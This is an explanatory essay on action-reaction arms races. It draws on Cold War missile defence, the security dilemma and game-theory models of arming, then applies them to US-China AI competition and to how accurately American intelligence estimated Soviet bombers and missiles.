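# Action and reaction in AI arms races: how rivals read and answer each other's moves

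## What an action-reaction arms race is

An action-reaction arms race is a rivalry in which one side's arming, or expected arming, causes the other to arm. Historians use the idea to explain why Britain and Germany built battleships against each other before the First World War. Strategists argued for much of the Cold War about whether it also explained American and Soviet missile forces. Since the mid-2010s, analysts have applied it to artificial intelligence (AI), with the United States and China as the main rivals. Critics of arms races say that both sides spend heavily and neither ends up safer. Whether they are right, as they sometimes are, depends on why each side armed, which is rarely clear from the number of weapons.

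### Racing and modernising

*The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne, 2021) adopts a definition that the strategist Colin Gray published in 1971. It requires two or more parties who see each other as adversaries, are rapidly enlarging or improving their forces, and shape those forces with general attention to each other's past, current and expected actions. By this definition, allies who rearm together are not racing each other, and a state that arms quickly is not racing another if it is arming against a third.

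Ordinary modernisation is harder to classify. Missiles age, materials and industrial processes change, and a better command system can lower the chance of accidental nuclear war. Two rivals may replace their submarines in the same decade because both fleets were wearing out. The useful test is whether a state would have built the same thing, at the same speed, if its rival had not changed its own forces. Military budgets are a poor guide to the answer because, as Trachtenberg and colleagues point out, a spending total does not show what a state is buying, and the official figure may be wrong.

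Their monograph argues against the claim that American programmes drive arms races, and it relies on interviews with former US officials, some of whom helped run those programmes. Even so, its distinction between racing and modernising holds up, as does its point that rivals can influence each other without matching each other. Better American air defences in the 1950s and early 1960s may have persuaded the Soviet Union to put less emphasis on bombers. In the early 1970s the United States gave up a comprehensive missile defence, and the Soviet Union went on to pursue missiles able to destroy hardened targets, possibly encouraged by American restraint.

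### The loop, step by step

Where a race does run on action and reaction, each turn of it has four steps.

1. One side makes a move: it tests a weapon, starts a construction programme, raises a budget or announces a plan.
2. The other side observes the move, usually late and in part, through satellites, spies, published documents or speeches.
3. From what it has observed, it infers how strong the rival is or soon will be, and what the rival wants.
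4. It responds. The first side observes that response, and the loop starts again with the roles reversed.

Soviet missile defence in the 1960s illustrates these steps. The Soviet Union began to install anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), interceptors meant to destroy incoming warheads, around Moscow, and American intelligence saw them. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* described what the US government had noticed over the year. A second type of system, which might have some ABM capability, was going up in other parts of the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union was also deploying protected intercontinental missiles faster than the previous year's intelligence estimate had forecast, though no faster than the "higher than expected" case on which the United States had based its own programme.

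Officials assumed that the Moscow defences would spread across the whole Soviet Union, since it seemed odd to defend only one city. McNamara, in *Long Road to Reykjavik*, later called this assumption "reasonable--but perhaps incorrect". A nationwide Soviet shield would have required large changes in American forces, and Congress wanted a countrywide American shield to match it.

The loop can break at any step. A government may miss a move, think it harmless, or find it alarming but decide that responding would cost too much. Richard Foster of the Stanford Research Institute, whom Trachtenberg and colleagues quote, observed in 1965 that some new weapons spending by one superpower had drawn no reaction from the other, and that some had drawn only imitation, which did nothing to counter the original weapon.

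### McNamara's speech of September 1967

McNamara gave the classic statement of the idea in a speech to newspaper editors and publishers in San Francisco on 18 September 1967. He said the two superpowers influenced each other's plans whether or not they meant to. "[A]ctions – or even realistically potential actions" on either side, he said, "necessarily trigger reactions" on the other (text reproduced in Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction*, 2014). He called this the action-reaction phenomenon and said it fuelled the arms race.

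Potential actions can drive an arms race as well as actual ones. If a government waits until a rival's weapon is in service, its own answer may come years too late, so it responds to what the rival could build. The rival then faces a real programme, even though the one that prompted it may never have existed.

McNamara's claim that intentions made no difference followed from American nuclear doctrine. As he explained in the same speech, *Mutual Deterrence* (McNamara, 1967), the United States had to be able to absorb a surprise nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker as a functioning society. Planners had to assume "a worst plausible case". He believed that the Soviet Union was not seeking the ability to disarm the United States in a first strike, but he called the question "in a sense" irrelevant because the United States would keep its power to retaliate either way. Under such a rule,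 the third step of the loop involves only estimating the rival's strength. If a Soviet missile defense might stop American warheads, the United States adds warheads, whatever the Soviet Union intends.

"Necessarily" is therefore too strong, because the reaction was automatic only under a requirement the United States had chosen, and even that requirement left some room for choice. By McNamara's figures, American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 nuclear weapons, and 400 of them, delivered on the Soviet Union, would destroy over a third of its population and half its industry. A surprise attack and Soviet defences would have reduced the 2,200, but the margin was wide enough that Washington could have left some Soviet moves unanswered. McNamara had helped to create that margin. In December 1962 he told President Kennedy that he would take the estimated requirement for strategic forces,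 "double it and buy it".

By 1967 he was applying the logic of reaction to his own country's plans. *U.S. to Build Missile Defense but Still Wants Arms Controls* (Gwertzman, 1967) reported from the speech that a heavy American missile defence would cost about $40 billion, and that the Soviet Union could defeat it by sending more warheads, or dummy warheads, than there were interceptors. The United States would then have to respond in turn.

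Yet in the same speech, McNamara announced a "thin" American missile defence, costing $5 billion, against the small missile force that China might have by the mid-1970s. He insisted that it made an arms agreement with Moscow no less urgent, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967). He also warned that pressure would build to expand it into a heavy system aimed at the Soviet Union.

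One can defend both halves of the speech at once. A shield too thin to blunt a Soviet attack gives Moscow little reason to add warheads, as long as Moscow believes it will stay thin. But the Chinese threat was an awkward justification. *The Wrong Race* (1967), a newspaper editorial on the speech, noted that McNamara had told the Senate in January that the decision could wait, and had since offered no new evidence that the danger from China had grown. In August, *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson* (1967) had described China's behavior as cautious and said there was "no reason for panic". It added that the system would also give American missile silos significant protection against a Soviet attack.

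The likeliest explanation comes from Morton Halperin, who worked in the Pentagon at the time. In his account, as retold by Krepon (2009) in *Hidden Agendas and Missile Defenses*, McNamara opposed missile defence but would not break with President Johnson over it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and many in Congress wanted an answer to the Moscow system, so Johnson was reacting to domestic pressure as well as to the Soviet Union. An anti-Chinese shield let him meet their demand while keeping arms talks with the Soviet Union alive.

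### The security dilemma

McNamara had made the case against missile defence to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, earlier in 1967. Kosygin replied that he saw nothing provocative in the Soviet system. He may well have meant it, since interceptors around Moscow could not attack anybody, but they could weaken the retaliation that the United States relied on for its safety.

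This is a security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes for its own safety can make others less safe, so they respond. The historian Herbert Butterfield and the political scientist John Herz each described it around 1950, and Herz named it. He traced it to anarchy, the absence of a government above states that could protect them from one another. Each state must look after itself, and none can be sure what the others will do with their weapons. Butterfield put more weight on fear and human sinfulness. He argued that statesmen know they mean no harm but forget that their rivals cannot see into their minds.

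Butterfield thought the dilemma lay at the root of all war. Herz disagreed, and the Second World War is the usual evidence for his view. Nazi Germany wanted conquest, so reassurance from its neighbours would not have removed its reason for arming. The dilemma in its pure form arises between security seekers, states that arm only because they fear attack or domination. A greedy state wants gains beyond its own security and would arm even if it were unafraid. As the political scientist Robert Jervis later argued, how severe the dilemma is also depends on the technology of the day.

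### Two models, opposite advice

A government that watches its rival arm has to decide which kind of state it faces. Jervis, in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), set out two accounts of how rivalries go wrong. On the spiral model, rivalry grows from mutual fear between states that would both accept the status quo. On the deterrence model, it comes from an aggressor, who reads restraint as weakness. (The label misleads a little, since much of deterrence theory makes no such assumption about the adversary.)

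MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a teaching memo on Jervis's chapter, explains how both models depend on misjudgement. In a spiral, a state threatens or punishes its rival, expecting it to behave better, but the rival becomes frightened or angry and behaves worse. The first state concludes that it was too mild and tries harsher measures. It draws this conclusion easily because it thinks circumstances forced it to act and assumes the rival knows this, so the rival's hostility looks like plain malice. The deterrence model requires two errors. First, a state makes concessions, expecting goodwill, but the rival concludes that threats work. Then, when the state finally stands firm, the rival does not believe it and pushes on, perhaps into war.

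Suppose that one state expands its missile force and its rival expands in turn. A believer in the spiral model thinks the rival is frightened and advises restraint, since more missiles would frighten it further. A believer in the deterrence model thinks the rival is ambitious and that the first expansion failed to discourage it, and so advises a larger one. Both have the same satellite photographs but disagree about the rival's motive. Each can also explain away a disappointing result by saying that the conciliation was too grudging or the firmness too weak.

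The best-known description of Soviet behavior in the arms race comes from Harold Brown, Secretary of Defense under President Carter: "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". Critics of the action-reaction idea quote it as proof that American restraint achieved nothing. It is evidence against the hope that Moscow would promptly copy American cuts, but it doesn't show why the Soviets kept building. A greedy state would behave as Brown described, but so would a fearful one still catching up after the American lead of the 1960s, or one whose arms factories kept producing out of inertia.

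The MIT memo lists conditions that should influence the choice between firmness and conciliation. Firmness is safest against an aggressor that knows it is one, because it will take any concession as a sign of weakness. Conceding to a strong rival is riskier than conceding to a weak one, and giving up resources that add to the rival's power is riskier still, since its aims may grow with its means. Other aggressors, such as the Kaiser's Germany in the memo's account, don't know that they are aggressors. They forget their own past provocations and feel wronged, so conciliation may be safer with them.

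Some arms races occur without misperception. Two governments may each judge correctly that the other is peaceful today, and still arm because neither can be sure the other's future leaders will be. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare reserve the term "spiral model" for conflicts that misperception feeds, and treat the tragic spirals of security competition separately.

### Reaction, accuracy and interest

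People arguing about arms races often confuse three questions: whether a side reacted to its rival, whether it judged the rival correctly, and whether reacting served its own interests.

A move is a reaction only if the rival's move caused it, and timing alone cannot establish that. A 1995 study for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which Trachtenberg and colleagues cite, concluded that the Soviet Union did respond to American advances in the quality of weapons. The quantity of Soviet weapons resulted mainly from the defence industry's need for steady production. The Soviet arsenal was thus only partly a reaction. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter dismissed the whole phrase as a "portentous tautology" because he thought it too loose to explain much.

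A government's reading of its rival can be reasonable and still be inaccurate. McNamara's assumption about a nationwide Soviet shield was reasonable given the evidence he had, but it may have been wrong. Such an error differs from one that a government could have avoided by looking harder, although the rival sees the same new missiles in both cases.

A reaction can be unwise even when it rests on an accurate judgement of the threat. The Soviet missiles were real, but McNamara thought that a $40 billion shield against them would not significantly improve American security, because the Soviet Union would add warheads to cancel it. A reaction to a doubtful threat can also prove useful. In Time's *The Missing Card* in 1967, an expert at the RAND Corporation defended the thin system as a diplomatic card that the United States had lacked. The superpowers did limit missile defences by treaty in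 1972, though the order of events does not prove that the thin system led to the treaty.

AI raises the same problems, but rivals' progress is harder to observe. Frontier models, the most capable AI systems, have both civilian and military uses, and private companies build most of them. A company can have a new capability for some time before outsiders learn of it, so a foreign government has to guess how strong its rival is and what its capabilities are for. That government may then base its spending on what it expects the rival to have soon, as McNamara said of missiles. Paul Scharre, a writer on autonomous weapons, warned in *Army of None* (2018) that competition for speed could push humans out of military decisions. Trachtenberg and colleagues quote the warning and reply that technical improvement is not by itself a sign of an arms race. Their objection has some force, because an American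 or Chinese company that trains a larger model may be responding to the other country, a domestic competitor or its own customers.

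## How a state infers a rival's intentions from its weapons

A government can count a rival's warships, but it has to infer their purpose. At the London naval conference of 1930, Japan wanted 70 percent of American strength in heavy cruisers, and the United States would accept only 60. A Japanese spokesman said that the extra American margin would make an attack on Japan possible, and that the Japanese public would suspect the United States of wanting to keep that possibility open. American naval officers agreed that a ratio of ten to six would endanger Japan's supremacy in its home waters, but this did not establish what the United States meant to do with its advantage.

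In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) described how states infer a rival's motives from the number and type of its weapons. He argued that the danger of misjudging those motives depends heavily on whether the technology of the day favors offense or defense, and on whether offensive weapons can be distinguished from defensive ones.

### Jervis's four worlds

One property is the offence-defence balance. Offence has the advantage when a state can destroy the other side's army and take its territory more easily than it can protect its own. In an arms race, if a dollar spent on defence offsets more than a dollar spent on attack, a state that feels less safe after its rival's build-up can restore its security by spending less than the rival did. The rival can then respond with a still smaller increase, and the arms race eventually stops. The balance also affects crises, because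 a state that would do better by striking than by waiting has a reason to attack first.

The other property is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. Fortresses and fixed guns are clearly defensive because they cannot be used to invade. Most weapons are harder to classify. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga told an interwar disarmament conference that a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Anti-aircraft missiles look defensive, but Egypt needed them to cover its troops when it attacked Israel in 1973. Jervis accepted that no clean definition exists but thought observers could often judge whether a weapon was more useful for attack or defense. Heavy mobile artillery, for example, is more useful to a state that has to break through fortifications than to one defending from behind them.

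Combining the two properties gives four possible worlds.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states buy what aggressors buy, and attack is the best protection. | A security dilemma, but a milder one. Peaceful states may all be able to feel safe at once. |
| **Offensive and defensive forces look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression can succeed. Peaceful states can arm differently and get warning of attack. | Doubly stable. Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive forces. |

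Jervis thought that most of history belonged in the top right. Fortifications and obstacles usually favoured the defender, but armies that could hold ground could also advance. In that world a state can infer little about a rival's motives from the type of weapons it buys, although it may learn more from the amount, and it can safely wait before reacting. In the bottom left, a peaceful state can show its intentions by buying only defensive arms. But if attackers have a very large advantage, defence becomes too expensive and even a peaceful state will want offensive weapons.

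Europe before 1914 came closest to the top left cell, mainly because of what its leaders believed. They expected short wars that the attacker would win, and trench warfare proved them wrong. Jervis concluded that Europe would have been doubly stable in the first decade of the twentieth century if its leaders had understood the technology they already had. This is hard to reconcile with his remark elsewhere in the article that nobody could have told offensive from defensive forces in Europe for most of the period between 1871 and 1914. The point about beliefs still holds, because governments arm according to the balance they think exists between offense and defense.

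He found a clearer example in nuclear weapons. Land-based missiles can retaliate against cities or attack the other side's missiles in their silos, so each side has to worry about how many the other has. A missile on a submarine is a poor weapon against other submarines. If each superpower had relied on submarines that the other could not hunt effectively, either could have built as many missiles as it liked without giving its rival a military reason to respond. The argument fails if leaders believe that having more missiles brings political advantages in a crisis, as many American officials did.

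### What a build-up reveals

Distinguishability determines how much an observer can learn from a rival's purchase of a weapon. The purchase shows that the buyer is greedy if only a greedy state would want the weapon, but it reveals little if a security seeker would want it too. The observer can make this inference exact with Bayes' rule, the standard method of revising a probability in light of evidence, by comparing how likely each type of state would be to buy the weapon.

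Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its rival is greedy. A greedy state would arm with probability 0.95, and a frightened security seeker with probability 0.7. Out of 1,000 such rivals, 300 would be greedy, and 285 of those would arm. The other 700 would be security seekers, and 490 of those would arm. If the government sees its rival arm, the chance that the rival is greedy therefore rises only slightly, from 30 percent to about 37 percent (285 out of 775).

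Now suppose the government forgets that its own forces frighten the rival. It assumes a security seeker would have almost no reason to arm and puts the probability that it will arm at 0.1. Only 70 of the 700 security seekers would then arm, and the estimate rises to 285 out of 355, about 80 percent. The error grows if the rival arms a second time. Assuming the two decisions are independent, the first observer's estimate rises to 44 percent and the forgetful one's to 97 percent.

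Restraint would have been much better evidence. If the rival had not armed, the first observer's estimate of the chance that it was greedy would have fallen from 30 percent to about 7 percent, because greedy states rarely hold back.

Real officials have reasoned like the forgetful observer. In 1949 the US Senate held hearings on the treaty that created NATO, and Senator Tom Connally suggested that only a state planning aggression had cause to fear it. Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed, and recalled the biblical saying that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth". Jervis cited the exchange as an example of the failure of empathy that contributes to spirals, since both men treated any objection as proof of guilt.

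But a low figure such as 0.1 can be correct. In January 1939 Mussolini assured Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, that Hitler was arming for defence. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack successfully, and asked what the additional arms were for. A security seeker in that position would have had little reason to keep arming. British leaders had earlier mistaken Hitler for a man with limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of how they understood the origins of the First World War.

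The political scientists Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd developed this reasoning into theories of arms races. Glaser, in the early 1990s, treated greed and insecurity as separate traits. A state can have both, so evidence that a rival is frightened does not show that it is harmless. In Kydd's *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997), each state is unsure what its rival wants and what its rival believes about it. Security seekers that trust the other side hold back, while fearful security seekers and greedy states both build. A build-up therefore gives even an observer who reasons perfectly more reason to worry, as in the example above. Jervis had put much of the blame for spirals on psychological bias, but Kydd showed that suspicion can grow without it.

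Whether a government should arm at an estimate of 37 percent depends on what it stands to gain or lose. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, use a simple game to connect belief to action. A security seeker gets 1 if both sides hold back, 0 if both arm, and *g* (less than 1) if it arms alone. It loses *l* if it holds back while the other arms. If a greedy rival always arms and a peaceful one holds back when the state does, the state should hold back as long as the chance of facing a greedy rival is below (1 − *g*) / (1 − *g* + *l*). When *g* and *l* are both 0.5, the limit is 50 percent, so the careful observer holds back and the forgetful one arms. If *l* rises to 2, the limit drops to 20 percent, and the state would arm on its original 30 percent suspicion, before the rival had done anything.

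Vulnerability therefore explains some of the behaviour that people often attribute to distrust. After the Napoleonic Wars, as Jervis describes, Britain could wait behind the Channel until an aggressor had shown its intentions. Austria had strong neighbours on several sides and might have been in grave danger if it had waited that long. The two governments could have had the same opinion of a third state and still followed different policies towards it.

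### How a small doubt can unravel restraint

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) showed that even a 1 percent chance of facing a committed aggressor can make an arms race certain.

In their model, two governments decide at the same moment whether to build a new weapon. If neither builds, each gets 0. A government that builds bears a cost *c*, which may be financial, political or moral, and which only it knows. If it builds alone, it also gains a small advantage, *μ*. A government that holds back while the other builds loses *d*, which is larger than any government's cost of building. Nearly all governments would therefore prefer that neither side build, but would rather build than be left behind. The exceptions are governments whose cost is below *μ*, which build whatever the other side does.

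In an invented example, *d* is 10, *μ* is 0.05, and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 5, so 1 percent of governments are committed armers. A government with a cost of 0.1 is not one of them, but it builds anyway to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing 10. So does every government with a cost below about 0.15, which brings the share of builders to 3 percent. Governments with slightly higher costs now face a 3 percent risk and build as well, and the share rises to 7 percent, then 15, 31, 62 and finally 100. Each government can follow this reasoning in advance, so both rivals build immediately, although there was a 98 percent chance that neither was a committed armer.

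The chain continues only if there are always enough governments just below a given cost to frighten the ones just above it. Baliga and Sjöström call this the multiplier condition. It requires *F*(*c*) × *d* to be at least *c* at every cost level, where *F*(*c*) is the share of governments whose cost is *c* or less. Suppose instead that the same 1 percent are committed armers but everyone else has a cost between 3 and 5. A 1 percent risk of losing 10 is an expected loss of only 0.1, so no other government arms. The chain also stops if one side's preferences are public knowledge.

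The result thus depends on wide uncertainty about how much each side dislikes arming. In Kydd's 1997 model, where states come in a few distinct types, security seekers have no reason to arm if greedy states are rare enough. It is hard to tell which version better describes two real governments, since how much each dislikes arming is assumed to be private. Still, a leader may need to worry about a chain of other people's fears, even when nobody in the chain is likely to be an aggressor.

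Diplomatic talk can break the chain, which is surprising because a government can say anything without penalty and always wants its rival to disarm. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, each side announces "Dove" or "Hawk" before deciding whether to build. Governments with the highest costs of arming say Dove and mean it. The most aggressive, including all the committed armers, also say Dove, because that makes the other side least likely to build. Those in between say Hawk. They care most about matching the other side's choice, and saying Hawk lets them predict it, since neither side builds if both say Hawk and both build if only one does.

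Once the middling governments have identified themselves, a peaceful government that hears "Dove" from its rival need only fear the most aggressive types. If those are rare, it can risk not arming, and the probability of an arms race falls from one to nearly zero. But the model has another possible outcome, in which both sides ignore everything they hear, so talk may help but isn't certain to.

Talk cannot expose a determined liar. In 1935 Hitler accepted a naval agreement that limited the German fleet to 35 percent of the British one, and he later repudiated it. Baliga and Sjöström class him as an insincere dove. Talk is also useless in a prisoner's dilemma, where both sides are known to prefer arming whatever the other does. Some statements are too implausible to reassure anyone. Kaiser Wilhelm II told an interviewer that his navy was meant for use against Japan. Kydd notes that this only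 made relations with Britain worse.

Two other works give more reason to think that restraint can survive. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2010) found that even statements an adversary loses nothing by making can change beliefs about its intentions when the threatened state can respond by arming, seeking allies or striking first. *Arms Races and War* (Balsgaard, 2016) studied a repeated version of Baliga and Sjöström's game, where governments are discouraged from arming by the fear of setting off a race in later rounds, a fear that is absent when the game is played only once.

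### Greedy rivals and changing governments

Believers in the deterrence model can accept this mathematics but reject the assumption that most rivals are peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that they assume mutual distrust and cannot settle whether it is the usual cause of conflict. Kydd's *Arms Races and Arms Control* models the hawks' view. In his model, two states have a real conflict of interest, and at least one is unsure whether the other can sustain higher military spending. Reassurance would not remove the conflict. The model also supports the familiar complaint that arms control is hardest to achieve when it is most needed.

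Researchers disagree about how often rivals are merely frightened. In his later work, Kydd concluded that tragic spirals between security seekers are probably a small share of conflicts, especially when information is good. Acemoglu and Wolitzky dispute this. Kydd modeled a single encounter, but they studied repeated ones in which a state may not know that its rival has misread it. They call this misunderstanding and distinguish it from mistrust of the rival's aims. Their example is Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan as Speaker of the US House, which most Americans thought was consistent with existing policy and China considered a serious escalation. When neither side knows what the other thinks it saw, one misreading can start a long conflict. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that such conflicts can remain fairly likely even as misreadings become extremely rare. Better intelligence may therefore help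 less than Kydd's result suggests.

Offensive realists, who hold that anarchy drives states to pursue as much power as they can get, object that a rival's intentions may soon change, even if a state reads them perfectly today. If a peaceful government has a 5 percent chance each year of giving way to a greedy one, the chance that this happens within ten years is about 40 percent, so a state gets little protection from concluding that its rival is probably not greedy today.

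In *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, Rosato (2026) argues that great powers always face the security dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete. He also argues that a theory based on the structure of the international system explains their behavior better than offence-defence theory does.

The risk that a rival's intentions will change justifies some insurance, but the amount varies. A state that will get several years' warning of a rival's offensive build-up can wait longer than one that will get none, which is why Jervis's point about distinguishability matters here. States also see some foreign arsenals as more threatening than others. After Hitler came to power, Britain and France each thought the other's rearmament made it safer, though neither could be sure who would govern the other in ten years.

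### Dual-use distinguishability and AI

A government may not know whether a rival's new AI model or data centre has a military purpose. In *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, a master's thesis at Oxford, Kot (2025) uses the term "dual-use distinguishability" for how easily a state can separate a technology's military applications from its civilian ones. When distinguishability is low, peaceful intentions are hard to verify, and Kot argues that fear and competition increase.

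Kot considers the country that owns a technology as well as the technology itself. If a government can easily make private companies serve its purposes, other states will worry about the technology those companies have. If the civilian and military industries share suppliers, research and staff, a civilian advance is more likely to end up in a weapon. An observer could therefore find the same chip more alarming in one country than in another.

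The thesis tests this on American export controls. From the 1990s the United States approved sales of dual-use goods to China for civilian purposes and refused those that would directly and significantly improve Chinese military capabilities. This policy works only if officials can tell civilian buyers from military ones. According to Kot, Xi Jinping's efforts to integrate Chinese society for national security made that harder. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced computing chips and chipmaking equipment to China much more broadly. The Commerce Department cited the Chinese military's use of supercomputers to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons.

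The account is plausible, but it needs to explain more fully why low distinguishability leads to greater fear. By Bayes' rule, an ambiguous act should hardly change a state's estimate of its rival's intentions. Suppose a greedy state would build large AI data centres with probability 0.95, and a security seeker, which also wants economic growth, would do so with probability 0.9. A state that thought its rival was 30 percent likely to be greedy should raise that estimate to only 31 percent after seeing it build the data centres.

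Low distinguishability can still lead to competition, because a state that wrongly trusts a rival loses more if the rival can turn its civilian computing power to military use. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's game, this greater loss is a larger *l*, which lowers the level of suspicion at which a security seeker arms. American officials could therefore have tightened controls without thinking any worse of China's aims. If they did come to think worse of them, ambiguity alone does not explain why. They may have had other evidence or made Acheson's mistake.

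Kot's evidence cannot separate the effect of distinguishability from that of China's growing power. In a 2018 article that Kot discusses, Andrew Kennedy and Darren Lim expect a dominant state to cut off technology to a rising challenger to protect its own position. If they are right, the controls would have been much the same even if Chinese companies had been fully independent of the state. Kot prefers an account based on mutual fear, partly because it allows for each side's reactions to the other, but acknowledges that a single case is a weak basis for a general theory. Kot also warns against drawing too sharp a contrast between American markets and Chinese state capitalism. A stronger test would compare China with a weaker or friendlier country whose companies are just as close to its government.

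Like officials in Washington, officials in Beijing have to infer their rival's intentions from ambiguous actions, such as the American controls on chips. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen said in April 2023 that the United States did not intend the controls to stifle China's economic modernisation, but one analyst whom Kot quotes thought they were meant to stop China becoming an economic equal. The United States might have restricted the chips whether it was concerned only with its security or determined to keep China down.

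AI belongs in the top row of Jervis's table, where offensive and defensive forces look alike. Its column is uncertain, because it isn't clear whether AI gives the advantage to offense or defense. Meserole (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma*, pointed out that strategists knew neither how armed forces would use AI in battle nor how powerful it would become. He also argued that strict export controls on both sides would leave each government less sure of the other's capabilities, since commercial markets show foreigners something of what a country's AI can do.

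## How accurately the superpowers estimated each other's missiles

To answer a rival's build-up, a government has to estimate the rival's strength as well as its intentions. In a popular account of arms races, governments usually overestimate their rivals' strength, so they build weapons to counter forces that never appear.

Declassified forecasts let us check this account for the American side of the Cold War. The forecasts of Soviet missile numbers were far too high in the late 1950s and too low for most of the 1960s. In the late 1970s, American intelligence knew how many missiles the Soviet Union had but overrated what they could do.

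### The bomber gap

On 13 July 1955, American air attachés in Moscow watched the Soviet Aviation Day display and counted 28 Bison bombers, a new type that might have the range to reach the United States. US Air Force analysts reasoned that the Soviets must have built about twice as many as they had flown, and raised their forecasts. In 1956 a National Intelligence Estimate, the intelligence agencies' joint forecast, predicted that the Soviets would have 500 long-range bombers within four or five years. Garthoff's review for the CIA, *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, gives the projections of 1955 to 1957 as 700 to 800 heavy bombers. The Soviet Union never fielded more than 150, plus about 50 used as tankers.

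The forecast rested only partly on the air show. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird), a CIA collection on the period, reprints a chapter in which the journalist Fred Kaplan reconstructs the rest. Analysts worked out the floor space of the Bison factory from German wartime photographs. They assumed that it ran two shifts, that its output would grow as American factories' output did, and that the Soviets would soon open a second plant. They also assumed that the Soviet Union meant to attack a long list of American targets, which by American calculations would take about 500 bombers, so evidence that pointed to that number looked right to them.

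CIA economists found the error by studying the numbers painted on the aircraft's tails. They saw numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. They concluded that the factory was building Bisons in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed. The Air Force replied that the sample was small and that the lack of sightings proved nothing. It also had an interest in a high estimate, since a large Soviet bomber force would justify a large American one. By 1958, photographs from U-2 reconnaissance aircraft had helped the CIA lower the forecast.

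While the agencies were overestimating the number of Soviet heavy bombers, they were underestimating the number of medium ones, which threatened Europe more than America. They expected the Soviet force of medium jet bombers to level off at about 700 by 1958, but by 1960 it was more than twice that size.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. Until then the American agencies had expected the first operational Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. In December 1957 they forecast 100 ICBMs by mid-1959 and as many as 500 by mid-1961, when the Soviet Union actually had four. Kaplan argues that the figure of 500 came from the discredited bomber forecast, and that the Air Force had replaced bombers with missiles while keeping its assumption about what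 the Soviet Union wanted.

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the Americans to overestimate his missile force. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact in a paper that June. A successful test and a satellite made the boast credible, and Soviet secrecy kept outsiders from checking it. A country can therefore overestimate its rival because the rival exaggerates its own strength. Khrushchev got the prestige he wanted from a missile force he did not have, but he also gave the Americans a reason to build more missiles of their own.

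The agencies approved their most important forecast of the period in February 1960. The Air Force dissented because it thought the later figures were too low.

| | Actual Soviet ICBM launchers | Joint forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The analysts had some evidence that the Soviet programme was slow. They had expected 30 to 40 test flights by mid-1959 but had detected only 25, and testing had paused for a long time in 1958 and 1959. The CIA, the Army and the Navy thought that the missile had problems, whereas the Air Force thought that testing had gone well and deployment was under way. Army and Navy intelligence made the lowest forecasts and came closest to the truth, but in August 1960 even they expected 200 launchers by mid-1963, more than twice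 the real number.

The Soviet leaders had decided to wait for a better missile, which nobody could have discovered by measuring factories. Their first ICBM was huge, needed a great deal of equipment on the ground, and could not stay fueled for long.

It was also hard to prove that missiles did not exist. By April 1960 analysts had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only the test range at Tyuratam, but the U-2 had not covered large parts of the country, so the Air Force could argue that the missiles were elsewhere. President Eisenhower had stopped the flights for 16 months at the height of the controversy, and they ended for good when the Soviet Union shot one down on 1 May 1960. That August, the first successful Corona satellite brought back more usable photographs than all 24 U-2 flights together. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and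 the British, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax. In June most of the agencies still believed there were 50 to 100 launchers. In September, with far more satellite coverage, they lowered the estimate to 10 to 25.

After the Soviet launches of 1957, according to Bird and Bird, the United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic attack programmes at once. It deployed its first ICBMs in 1959 and was probably ahead from then on. The overestimate surely helped these programmes along, but it is hard to say how much, because Sputnik and the ICBM test would have alarmed Washington even if the agencies had forecast Soviet deployment perfectly. The American build-up also continued after the agencies corrected their figures. McNamara made his remark about doubling the requirement for strategic forces in December 1962, more than a year after the correction.

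### Wohlstetter's 51 predictions

The missile gap became the standard example of American exaggeration, and many writers treated it as typical. Wohlstetter tested whether it was in *Is There A Strategic Arms Race?* (1974). He went through the Secretary of Defense's annual statements from 1962 to 1972 and collected all 51 long-range forecasts of Soviet strategic missiles and bombers that he could check by mid-1972.

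He preferred these statements to the intelligence estimates because the Secretary gave precise figures and used them to justify American programmes. The Secretary had also said that the top of his range was higher than the highest figure in the national estimates, so using his statements should have made any exaggeration easier to find.

| | Forecasts | Soviet force exceeded the middle of the range | Soviet force exceeded the top of the range | Middle of the range as a share of the actual force (average) |
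|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 11 | 11 | 9 | 67% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 14 | 12 | 74% |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 13 | 12 | 91% |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 11 | 9 | 77% |
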